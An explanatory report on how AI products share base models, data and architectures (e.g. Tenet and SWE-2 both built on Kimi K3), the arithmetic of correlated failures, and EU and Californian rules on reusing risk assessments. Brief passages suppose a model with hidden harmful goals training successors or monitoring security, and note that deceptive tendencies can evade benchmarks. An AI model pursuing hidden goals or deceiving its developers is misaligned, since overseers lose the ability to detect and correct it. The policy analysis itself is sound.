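# Grouping AI systems by developer, lineage or architecture: oversight benefits and shared failures

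## What AI systems share, and how shared faults change the odds

Most of today's AI products run on large language models, programs that write text and code, and increasingly take actions, by predicting what should come next. Training such a model from scratch takes so much data and computing power that few organisations do it, and many companies adapt a model that somebody else has trained. Products with different names and owners can therefore be very similar internally. Regulators, buyers and researchers can group them by developer (the organisation that trains and releases a model), by lineage (the chain of earlier models and model-written data from which a model descends) or by architecture (the design of the network). Grouping can reduce the work of oversight, because one inspection or repair may serve many systems. It can also identify systems that will fail together. When many users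 rely on the same or closely similar systems, researchers call this a monoculture, a term from farming.

Kimi K3 is a good example. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released it in July 2026 with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained network and build on it. Moonshot offers K3 in its own chat service. Harvey, a legal technology firm, trained K3 further on legal work to make Tenet, according to Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview*. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, trained K3 further on software engineering to make SWE-2, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-2 Models by Cognition* (2026). A lawyer who uses Tenet and a programmer who uses SWE-2 deal with different vendors and can't tell from the product names that the two are related, but both products are built on the same base model, which came from a single general training run at Moonshot.

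Harvey named its base model openly, which vendors do not always do. When Cursor, the maker of a popular coding tool, released its Composer 2 model earlier in 2026, the announcement did not say where the model came from. Within hours, a developer found an internal label in the tool's responses that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model. According to Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy*, Cursor then confirmed that it had built on Kimi and said that about a quarter of the total training compute had gone into the Kimi weights and the rest into its own training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report on Chinese models that companies across the American economy already use them widely and that much of this use is hard to track.

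### How a model is made, and what can be shared

Developers need a lot of data to train a model. SemiAnalysis reports that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of words and images), on top of the data used for the model before it. Developers who work separately still collect much of the same public internet, so a falsehood that is common online can reach all of them. They can also train a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Thinking Machines, an American lab, did the general training of its model Inkling independently, but started the next stage with text written by Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *To Distill, or Not to Distill?*. Some of Inkling's training therefore came from Kimi, even though Inkling contains none of Kimi's weights.

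AI systems can also share an architecture, the design that sets how many layers the network has, how they pass information along, and which parts switch on for a given token. Training stores knowledge in the weights, the billions or trillions of numbers inside the design, so the design alone holds none. Two networks with the same design and different weights are like two spreadsheets with the same layout and different figures. Labs publish their designs and borrow freely from each other. A shared design mainly leads to shared software, and a bug in the standard code for running that design can affect every model that uses the code.

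General training, or pre-training, then runs the data through the network repeatedly, adjusting the weights so that the network gets better at predicting the next token. The result is the base model. Pre-training is the expensive step, so its result is the part most worth reusing. A company that builds on a base model takes on all its weights, including any errors in them. Reuse is also concentrated. According to Sequoia Capital, citing the ATOM report, 69% of new open-model adaptations in February 2026 started from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, up from 1% in January 2024.

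Vendors customise the model through further training. Harvey gave K3 a short request of the kind a law partner might write, a folder of client documents, and tools for searching and drafting. Another model then graded the work against an expert checklist averaging about 50 points, and the training procedure favoured attempts that scored better than others at the same task. Harvey did this with about 1,750 tasks, on roughly 150 processors, over two months. It used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of corrections on top of them.

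Tenet completed almost twice as many of the held-out tasks in Harvey's own benchmark as K3 did, a gain of 9 percentage points. On the hard questions of a separate test of professional reasoning, the score rose only from 36.0% to 36.8%, which is not a statistically significant change. So two months of training changed a good deal about how the model works through a long assignment but, as far as that test can measure, little about how it reasons through a hard legal or financial question. Harvey also chose another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, as the grader, which gives Tenet a second tie to Moonshot that the phrase "a K3 base" leaves out. Any consistent errors in K2.6's grading could have trained Tenet in the wrong direction.

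Developers can also deliberately train a derivative to behave differently from its base. Cognition reported that Kimi K2.7 completed 87% of a set of tasks that other models refuse over human-rights concerns, so it trained SWE-1.7, its coding model built on K2.7, to behave differently. Anyone who had tested K2.7 on those tasks and assumed SWE-1.7 would respond the same way would have been wrong.

After training, the vendor writes system instructions, which the model receives before each user's request and which set its role and limits. Even unrelated models can acquire a common weakness at this stage. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that agents on different base models typically share a prompt template, a source of evidence and overlapping training data. Their example is a system that looks up the official hazard warnings for a chemical.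 One agent finds the right web page, a second captures it as images, and a third reads off the warnings. The team tried replacing the third agent with three, on models from three different developers. This guards against one model misreading the page, but all three will read the wrong page if the first agent fetches it.

The last thing AI systems can share is hosting, the servers and software that run the finished model. Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs open models for others, worked with Harvey on Tenet, and Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through its platform. A fault at such a host could affect customers of several vendors at the same time. Systems can also share weights without sharing a host. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Moonshot has been in talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their clouds. Running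 K3 on all three would make it fairly safe from a single outage, but the copies would have the same weights and presumably give the same wrong answers.

### Three groupings that cut across each other

Grouping by developer and grouping by lineage can give very different results, as Cognition's coding models show. The company said only that SWE-1.5 used a leading open-source base model. *US "vibe coding" startups soar in value* (Maruccia) reported that users who asked the tool about its origins got answers pointing to GLM, a series from the Chinese developer Zhipu, and that Zhipu itself suggested the base was GLM 4.6. SWE-1.6 used the same pre-trained model, according to *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026). SWE-1.7 moved to Kimi K2.7, and SWE-2 to Kimi K3. Although the names suggest successive versions of one product, the series has used three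 base models from two other companies, and SWE-2 is more closely related to Harvey's legal model than to SWE-1.6.

Grouping by architecture gives different groups again. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 is closer in design to DeepSeek V3, a model from a rival Chinese lab, than to its own successor, K3. Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 share one design, and SemiAnalysis notes that their configuration file lists the architecture as DeepSeek V3's. DeepSeek and Moonshot each trained their own weights, so the models have separate lineages despite having nearly the same architecture. For K3, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* describes a network built on the company's own methods for attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text while it processes the current token.

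| Model | Developer | Starting point | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | own general training | DeepSeek V3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 base | DeepSeek V3 |
| Composer 2 | Cursor | Kimi K2.5 | DeepSeek V3 |
| SWE-1.6 | Cognition | apparently GLM 4.6 | GLM |
| SWE-1.7 | Cognition | Kimi K2.7 | DeepSeek V3 |
| SWE-2 | Cognition | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 |
| Tenet | Harvey | Kimi K3 | Kimi K3 |

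Even this table oversimplifies, because descent comes in degrees. Composer 2 got about a quarter of its training compute from Kimi, while Inkling got some starter data but no weights. Thomson Reuters' document-review model, Thomson-1, is two steps removed from Qwen, since Nolan reports that the company built it on Snowdon, its own earlier adaptation of Qwen. Whether any of these models belongs in a group with its ancestor depends on what the group is for. Someone tracing a corrupted weight file can ignore Inkling, but someone worried about bad habits in Kimi's writing needs to include it.

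### The arithmetic of failing together

Systems show correlated failure when they fail on the same occasions more often than they would if their failures were independent. One possible explanation for this pattern is a common cause, which is a single fault or event that makes several systems fail together, such as a wrong fact in a base model, a misleading document that every system reads, or an outage at their shared host. Another is item difficulty, since two models with nothing in common may both get a hard question wrong.

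A simple model lets us calculate the consequences exactly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) uses a common-shock model, in which a shock sometimes makes every system fail at once and the systems otherwise fail independently. As an illustration, suppose the shock has probability 0.03 and each system has a 0.10 chance of failing when there is no shock.

Take 10,000 cases. On 300 of them the shock defeats everything. On the other 9,700, any given system fails one time in ten, which makes 970 failures. One system therefore fails on 1,270 cases, or 12.7%:

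0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10 = 0.127

Now take two systems. Both fail on the 300 shock cases, and by coincidence on one in a hundred of the rest, which adds 97. That makes 397 cases, or 3.97%. Two independent systems with the same individual failure rate would both fail on 0.127 × 0.127, or 1.61%. The pairwise error correlation takes the gap between those two figures and scales it, so that 0 means no connection and 1 means that the systems always fail together:

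(0.0397 − 0.0161) ÷ (0.127 × 0.873) ≈ 0.21

A correlation of 0.21 does not look alarming. A buyer might reasonably read it as a sign that the two systems are mostly independent and that a third would make the arrangement very safe. With three systems, though, the all-fail rate (the share of cases on which every system is wrong) is

0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10³ ≈ 0.031

or about 3.1%. Three independent systems would all fail on 0.127³, about 0.2% of cases. The real figure is 15 times higher.

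| Number of systems | All-fail rate with the shock | All-fail rate if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 3.97% | 1.61% |
| 3 | 3.10% | 0.20% |
| 5 | 3.00% | 0.003% |
| 10 | 3.00% | about 1 case in 900 million |

For m systems the formula is 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10ᵐ. If the shock defeats every added system too, each one divides the second term by ten but leaves the first unchanged, so the total can approach 3% but never go below it. Choosing among the systems' answers, by vote or otherwise, doesn't help when the shock occurs, because none of the answers is right.

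The shock accounts for only 24% of any one system's failures (0.03 out of 0.127), but for 97% of the cases in which all three fail. Ordinary quality work can therefore miss the problem. If the vendors halve each system's separate failure rate, from 0.10 to 0.05, individual failures drop from 12.7% to 7.9%, but the all-fail rate for three systems barely moves, from 3.10% to 3.01%. Halving the chance of the shock instead reduces individual failures only to 11.4%, but cuts the all-fail rate to 1.6%.

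Reliability engineers do a similar calculation for physical equipment. Tunctürk and colleagues apply it to AI agents by treating a fraction of the strongest agent's failures as shared and the rest as independent. In the example above, that fraction is 24%. Nobody can look up this fraction in a product's specifications, and Tunctürk and colleagues try a range of values from 0% to 100%.

A buyer can work out how often two systems fail together from their individual failure rates and the correlation between them. For three or more systems, Chen shows that this is impossible in principle, because the same individual failure rates and pairwise correlations are compatible with different all-fail rates. Using the figures above, suppose each of three systems fails on 12.7% of cases and each pair fails together on 3.97%, so that every pairwise correlation is 0.21. The all-fail rate could be anywhere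 from zero, if the third system always succeeds when the other two fail, to 3.97%, if it always fails when they do. Finding the actual rate requires running all the systems on the same cases and counting how often they all fail.

Counting failures cannot identify their cause, because the formula treats all shocks the same way. Chen describes the shock as a query that is hard for every model at once, which is closer to item difficulty than to an inherited flaw. Yet 3% of very hard questions and a 3% flaw in a common base model would produce identical totals. The difference matters because replacing one system with an unrelated one helps against the inherited flaw but not the hard questions. To distinguish the two, an investigator has to compare related and unrelated models on the same cases. In this comparison, Chen found that errors were only modestly more correlated within model families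 than across them.

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what to do. One view is to oversee systems by group, because one investigation can find a fault that three systems share and one repair can remove it. In the example, that repair cuts each system's failure rate from 12.7% to 10%, and the all-fail rate from 3.1% to 0.1%. Another view is to use systems from different groups, on the grounds that nobody finds every shared fault in time. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) lists "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, among the main ways such systems fail. If the 3% fault belongs to one lineage, and one of the three systems comes from an unrelated lineage with the same overall failure rate and nothing else in common, the all-fail rate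 drops from 3.1% to about 0.5%. Sceptics doubt an assumption behind both views, that faults stop roughly at the boundaries of a developer, lineage or architecture. They argue that further training can remove a fault from one derivative and leave it in another, that data and prompts can carry a fault between unrelated systems, and that unrelated systems can fail on the same hard questions. They think a buyer should measure which systems actually fail together, and use developer, lineage or architecture only as a rough guide to which ones might.

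## The case for overseeing AI systems by developer or model family

Supporters of oversight by group argue that what an inspector learns about one model, or about the company that trained it, is useful enough for the next model that starting from scratch would waste scarce effort. This can be true even if some faults extend beyond a single model family. European and Californian rules already contain versions of this idea. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) defend a broad version for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. They argue that a statute "should aim its coverage at large AI developers rather than AI models or uses".

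### Four arguments for grouping

Thorough testing is slow, and grouping related models can reduce the amount needed. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a set of commitments that companies can sign to show compliance with EU law, suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations of a serious risk. It names four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. At 20 days per evaluation, a developer that releases three sizes of one model faces twelve evaluations and 240 business days of evaluation time if no results carry over. Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*, uses Anthropic's Claude models to show how grouping helps. If Anthropic can show that Opus, the largest, is safe, and puts similar safeguards on the smaller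 Sonnet and Haiku, most of the effort can go into Opus. Evidence that the strongest model can't help someone build a weapon is good evidence about the weaker ones, but a clean result for Haiku would be little evidence about Opus.

An inspector can also compare a model with its relatives. Suppose a new model refuses 80% of dangerous requests. That figure means little by itself, but if the model's predecessor and two siblings all refuse about 97%, something has probably gone wrong, and the inspector knows to look at what the developer did differently. Signatories of the Code have to describe how each model's design, training and abilities differ from those of their other models and report test scores across versions, which provides material for such comparisons. However, a fault that every sibling shares looks normal, so an inspector who compares Claude models only with other Claude models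 will miss it.

Limited expertise is another reason to group AI systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect regulators to be short of time, attention and technical competence even if they have plenty of money. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the same worry. In a statement published with Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the EU to expand its AI Safety unit to 100 people. They had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies but warned that hundreds of models might cross the law's computing threshold within a few years. A unit of 100 would have roughly 7 to 20 people for each company, but only one for every three models if 300 crossed the threshold.

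A team that stays with one developer can learn how it trains its models and what its internal tests tend to miss. The team can also look for dangers that no test of a model would reveal. Ball and Ramakrishnan give examples such as a company that guards a powerful training method badly, fails to vet employees who might sabotage its safety systems, or quietly abolishes an internal check. They also imagine a developer with two models, a very capable agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. Each might pass inspection alone even though the two would be dangerous together.

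Finally, overseeing the developer targets the party best able to fix a fault. A law firm that uses Tenet can't retrain K3, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that users can rarely detect a dangerous tendency that arose in training. The developer has the training data and the original weights, and it can retrain, restrict or withdraw the model. Signatories of the Code commit to taking such steps when a risk becomes unacceptable, and to deciding in advance which senior people are responsible. However, developers have less control over models with open weights. If Moonshot stopped serving K3, downloaded copies would still work.

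Only some of these arguments require the models in a group to resemble each other. Reusing tests and spotting outliers do, but specialist inspectors and clear responsibility require only that one company makes the decisions. If Anthropic's models failed in quite different ways, reusing Opus's results for Haiku would look reckless, but a team that knew Anthropic well would still be useful.

### What EU developers may reuse

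The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code's safety chapter describes one way to meet them. To reuse earlier work, a developer first needs a "safe reference model". This is a model that was already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025, or one that has been through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The Code treats the first of these conditions as met for the developer's own models.

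The developer can then treat another model as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three conditions:

- The developer has looked for new ways in which the model could cause the harm in question, and foresees none that differ materially from those of the reference model.
- The model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
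- The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other grounds for thinking the risk is higher.

The developer makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model could qualify for weapons and fail for cyberattacks. It compares single versions of models rather than whole product lines, and it must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge. Copies of the Code differ on whether the third condition mentions architecture. The PDF from Samwald and colleagues includes architectural details among the differences that a developer must consider, while Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, an online edition by one of the vice-chairs, lists only capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.

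| Task | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
|---|---|
| Have independent evaluators test the model | Not required |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release | Not required |
| Update the report on a top model every six months | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the report | Not required |
| Identify risks and run benchmarks | Required |
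| Run internal evaluations | Required, but without repeating work that is still appropriate |
| Send the AI Office a report that justifies the comparison | Required |
| Maintain safeguards, monitor use and report serious incidents | Required |

The text mainly reduces outside scrutiny and publication for the smaller models in a family, but a developer must still assess each model and justify the comparison in writing. Campos's claim that developers will have very few specific things to do for these models therefore goes a little further than the text.

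If the reference model turns out to be unsafe, the Code gives the developer six months to find another suitable reference or complete everything it skipped. That is a long time for a model to stay in use when the comparison that justified skipping those steps no longer holds. The developer may have to act sooner under other provisions, because a serious incident involving a similar model can require it to reassess, and the Code counts reference models as similar.

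Under the Code, a developer can reuse a risk assessment across its own models much more easily than different developers can across models of the same lineage. Harvey built Tenet on K3 and has K3's weights, but to use K3 as a reference it would also need all the other information that a full risk assessment requires. K3 came out a year after the Code, so for it to qualify, Moonshot would also have had to complete that assessment and report to the AI Office. Moonshot isn't among the signatories listed on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code could therefore allow reuse between two models that one company trained separately but not between two that share nearly all their weights.

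The Code is voluntary, and the Commission accepts it as an adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have not signed. The underlying law binds companies whether or not they sign. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

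### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan begin with the problem of deciding which models a law should cover. Lawmakers usually set a threshold for training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. The larger o1 model got better at many tasks when it had more time to work on a question, an improvement that training compute doesn't measure.

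They would use the company's spending as the trigger instead. Their example is a law covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms work at the frontier. That list is short and changes slowly enough for legislators who are not AI experts to keep track of it.

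This approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, a problem for any rule about models. Developers fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to new software, and requiring a full set of disclosures after every small change makes little sense. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a covered company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency in any of its models, and also report big decisions as it makes them. These requirements would apply whether the company called a change an update or a new release.

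Problems with one model may also spread within a company. A developer could use a model with hidden harmful goals to train its successors, update other models or monitor the company's security. It therefore makes sense to oversee a developer's models together, even when they have different architectures and were trained separately.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, combines the two approaches. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and other material changes the developer makes. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

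SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers have further duties that apply to the whole company. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, review it every year, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. SB 53 largely lets these developers decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, but their published framework must explain how they decide.

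Ball and Ramakrishnan had described this kind of law, in which models trigger duties that apply to the company, as a possible intermediate step. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal legislation, reports that three states now have laws requiring frontier safety frameworks. At the federal level, by contrast, it reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

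### The comparison with certified aircraft and cars

Aviation regulators have long overseen aircraft by type. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration examines a new design and issues a type certificate. The manufacturer must then show that each aircraft it builds conforms to that design, so the regulator doesn't have to repeat the flight tests for every aircraft. If a part proves defective, the regulator can order a repair on every aircraft of that type. In Europe, an authority similarly approves a vehicle type, and the manufacturer certifies that each car matches it.

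The case for inspecting by type is stronger for exact copies of a model than for aircraft. Two aircraft of the same type differ slightly when they leave the factory and more as they age, whereas unaltered copies of K3's weights are identical. An inspector therefore needs to examine only one copy of the weights, although hosts can run the copies with different software and instructions.

The comparison is weaker for models that change often. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI is more like banking than medicine, and write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". In their account, regulators can approve a drug as a product because it does not usually become more dangerous through anything the company does after it leaves the factory. They supervise the bank itself because a failure in its processes can make its products risky overnight. The Code's list of changes that can undermine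 an earlier assessment supports this view. The list includes further training, but also new tools and more computing power during use, which do not alter the weights, so an approval that covered only the weights would miss them.

Aircraft certification also relies on decades of agreement about which tests matter. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that AI researchers still disagree about how to measure dangerous tendencies and which ones should cause alarm. Certification would therefore be weaker evidence of safety for a model than for an aircraft.

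Car regulators also face frequent updates, because manufacturers now send software to cars after selling them. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer needs a certificate for its process of managing updates, as well as approval for the vehicle type. An update that affects an approved feature can require further approval. This is probably the best model for AI. Regulators would approve a particular version, supervise the company's process for changing it, and review the system again when a change is significant.

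### Objections and replies

Critics of reuse point out that a little further training can change a model's behaviour. Cognition's SWE-1.7, which deliberately departs from its Kimi base, is one example. A much more serious example comes from aviation. In 2017, the Federal Aviation Administration approved the Boeing 737 MAX as an amendment to a certificate from the 1960s. The new version had flight-control software that could push the nose down because of a faulty reading from one sensor, and this software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people.

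Defenders of the Code can reply that a developer cannot rely on family resemblance alone and must compare specific versions, run benchmarks and look for relevant differences. This is a good answer for capabilities, because a benchmark can show that a smaller model knows no more biology than a larger one in the same family. It is a weaker answer for tendencies such as deceiving users, because two models with equal scores can behave very differently, and the third condition covers only differences that the developer knows about or has reason to suspect. A developer can therefore reuse results more safely for the risk of weapons than for the risk of losing control of a model. Comparing models does not make reuse safe in either case if the reference model has a hidden flaw that related models inherit.

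Specialists who work closely with one company may also come to share its views. This worry is especially acute for a self-regulatory organisation that the US executive branch is considering, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. According to an article in Lawfare, every regulatory scheme risks capture by industry, and the best protection is careful design of the body's governance and its relationship with a supervising agency. Companies could appeal the body's decisions to that agency and then to a federal court, but these appeals would do more to protect companies from a harsh regulator than to correct a lenient one.

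ARI writes that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. Outside evaluators are one remedy. The Code requires them to be financially independent of the developer, which can normally delay their findings by no more than 30 business days. But the Code drops the requirement for outside evaluators when a developer judges a model to be similarly safe, which is also when an inspector depends most on the developer's judgement. The AI Office does receive the developer's written justification, so much depends on how closely its staff read it. Occasional outside tests of models that have qualified for reuse would be a cheap extra check.

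A company might also split itself into smaller ones to stay under a spending or revenue threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that such a split would be easy to spot because there are so few firms at the frontier. SB 53 addresses such splits by counting affiliates' revenue.

Small companies that build on other people's models are a harder problem. Even if every processor Harvey used to train Tenet had performed 10¹⁵ operations per second for the full two months, the total would be about 8 × 10²³, less than 1% of the SB 53 threshold. Harvey is therefore far from being a frontier developer, unless the law also counts the compute that Moonshot spent on K3. In the text of SB 53 published by AGORA, California's legislature says it wants to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but accepts that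 their models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

Under EU rules, a company that modifies another developer's model can become the provider of the modified version. Zacherl's edition of the Code states that the Code's transparency commitments should then cover only the modification. This keeps the company's burden small, but it works well only if the original developer has documented the rest of the model.

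*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators have been able to concentrate on a few companies because progress depended on enormous training runs, which use so much computing power and energy that governments can track them. If more progress comes from cheaper methods, the gap could widen, because dangerous capabilities could appear in companies that no spending threshold covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this but would still regulate the largest developers, because the newest risks are likely to appear there first. They would also invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from misuse. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate everyone else. California's Department of Technology must revisit the problem and recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer.

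## The case that systems with a common origin fail together

Copies and derivatives of one model are easier to inspect together because they share many features. Critics of monoculture argue that these features also let a single fault or attacker affect all of them. On this view, testing systems one at a time misses part of the danger, and buyers should sometimes accept a less accurate or more expensive system because it differs from those others use.

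### The argument in computer security

The argument became prominent in a dispute over Microsoft Windows, which accounted for 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) compared this dominance to planting a single crop. Worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, had recently attacked millions of Windows computers. Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses, which the worms' makers could easily predict. Geer and colleagues called this rapid spread "cascade failure".

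Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversification. Redundancy means keeping spares, such as a backup generator. It works well against random faults because two machines rarely break down by chance at the same moment, but it does little against a worm because a spare with the same weakness falls to the same attack. Diversification means using more than one kind of machine or operating system, which limits how far an attack can spread. Geer and colleagues thought experts could guard a small number of vital computers, such as those that control flights at an airport, but they worried more about the millions of ordinary machines whose owners know little about security.

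The analyst Michael Gartenberg, quoted in Internet News' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, replied that hackers go after any popular system. Mac users, he pointed out, had regular virus problems in the early 1990s, when Apple had a double-digit market share. His point about which systems attract attacks is reasonable, but he doesn't address how far each attack spreads. If two unrelated operating systems each ran half the world's computers, criminals might write twice as many worms, but each worm could reach only half the machines.

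The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the American antitrust case, published the report. Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake after co-writing it, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). In March 2006, Microsoft announced that it would scramble code in Windows Vista to make it more resistant to viruses and worms. A developer can therefore add some diversity to its own product without customers switching to a rival.

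*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies the argument to AI that writes, defends and tests software. It warns that if similar models do all three jobs, the model that writes the code can introduce a flaw that the defender misses and the tester never looks for.

### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

A worm or a crop disease is an unusual event, so a monoculture might still cost nothing in ordinary times. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual happens. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates:

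1. Each firm decides how to rank the candidates. It can rely on its own recruiter or on an algorithm that a vendor offers to both firms. The algorithm is more accurate.
2. The two recruiters make independent mistakes, but firms that choose the algorithm receive identical rankings.
3. Chance decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the top candidate on its ranking, and the other firm takes the highest remaining candidate on its own.

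A small example shows why the second firm benefits from an independent ranking. Suppose Ann would be worth 10 to either firm, Ben 5 and Cal nothing. One of the formulas that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, the Mallows model, makes a ranking less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order:

Pr(ranking) = φ⁻ᵈ ÷ Z

Here d is the number of wrongly ordered pairs, φ measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With φ = 2, each wrongly ordered pair halves the probability.

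| Ranking | Wrongly ordered pairs | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Cal | 0 | 8/21 |
| Ann, Cal, Ben | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Ann, Cal | 1 | 4/21 |
| Ben, Cal, Ann | 2 | 2/21 |
| Cal, Ann, Ben | 2 | 2/21 |
| Cal, Ben, Ann | 3 | 1/21 |

If both firms use the same ranking, the firm that hires second gets the second name on the list. That is Ann in 6 of 21 cases, Ben in 9 and Cal in 6, so the firm's average hire is worth 5. If the second firm instead uses its own ranking, equally accurate but with separate mistakes, its average hire is worth 5.27.

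| Whom the first firm hires | Probability | Second firm's average hire, same ranking | Second firm's average hire, independent ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 12/21 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Ben | 6/21 | 6.67 | 7.62 |
| Cal | 3/21 | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| Overall | | 5.00 | 5.27 |

The whole gain comes from cases where the first firm hires Ben. A ranking with Ben at the top has already wrongly placed Ann below him, and in a third of cases it also places her below Cal. A fresh ranking places her below Cal in only 5 of 21 cases.

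Now suppose the vendor's algorithm is slightly better than the recruiters, with φ = 2.15. It puts Ann first 59% of the time, compared with 57% for a recruiter. Each firm has an even chance of hiring first, and its average hire is worth:

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This firm uses its recruiter | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

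Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore choose it and get 6.17 each, although they would have got 6.21 if both had kept their recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which opening a new road can slow everyone's journey.

They prove that under the Mallows model, this outcome occurs at some level of algorithmic accuracy, whatever the candidates are worth. Under the Plackett-Luce model, another well-known model of error, sharing has no effect. In a simulation with 15 candidates and another type of random error, the second firm did better by using the same ranking as its competitor.

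The harm may also be small. It is 0.7% in the example above, and it disappears if φ rises to 2.25, because the algorithm's accuracy then outweighs the loss of independence. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case with a loss of about 4%, and another with three firms in which the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) later showed that firms that each choose their own best source of advice get at least half of the best possible total value, however many firms there are, if no hire has negative value and the rankings are more often right than wrong about any two candidates. The theory shows that monoculture can do harm without any shock, but gives little reason to expect a disaster in ordinary conditions.

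### Whether shared components lead to shared failures

In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the firms that choose the algorithm all use exactly the same one. Products such as Tenet and SWE-2 share only some components. For such cases, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues proposed a component-sharing hypothesis in *Picking on the Same Person* (2022). It predicts that if organisations use systems with common training data or a common base model, more people will get a bad result from every one of them. Their main example of such a "systemic failure" is a job applicant whom every employer rejects.

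The measure of this effect is the observed rate of systemic failure divided by the rate that independent systems would produce. A value of 1 means that all the systems fail the same person no more often than chance would predict. The three systems with a common shock in the first section would score about 15. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that any such figure depends on what researchers treat as independence and on which models and questions they include.

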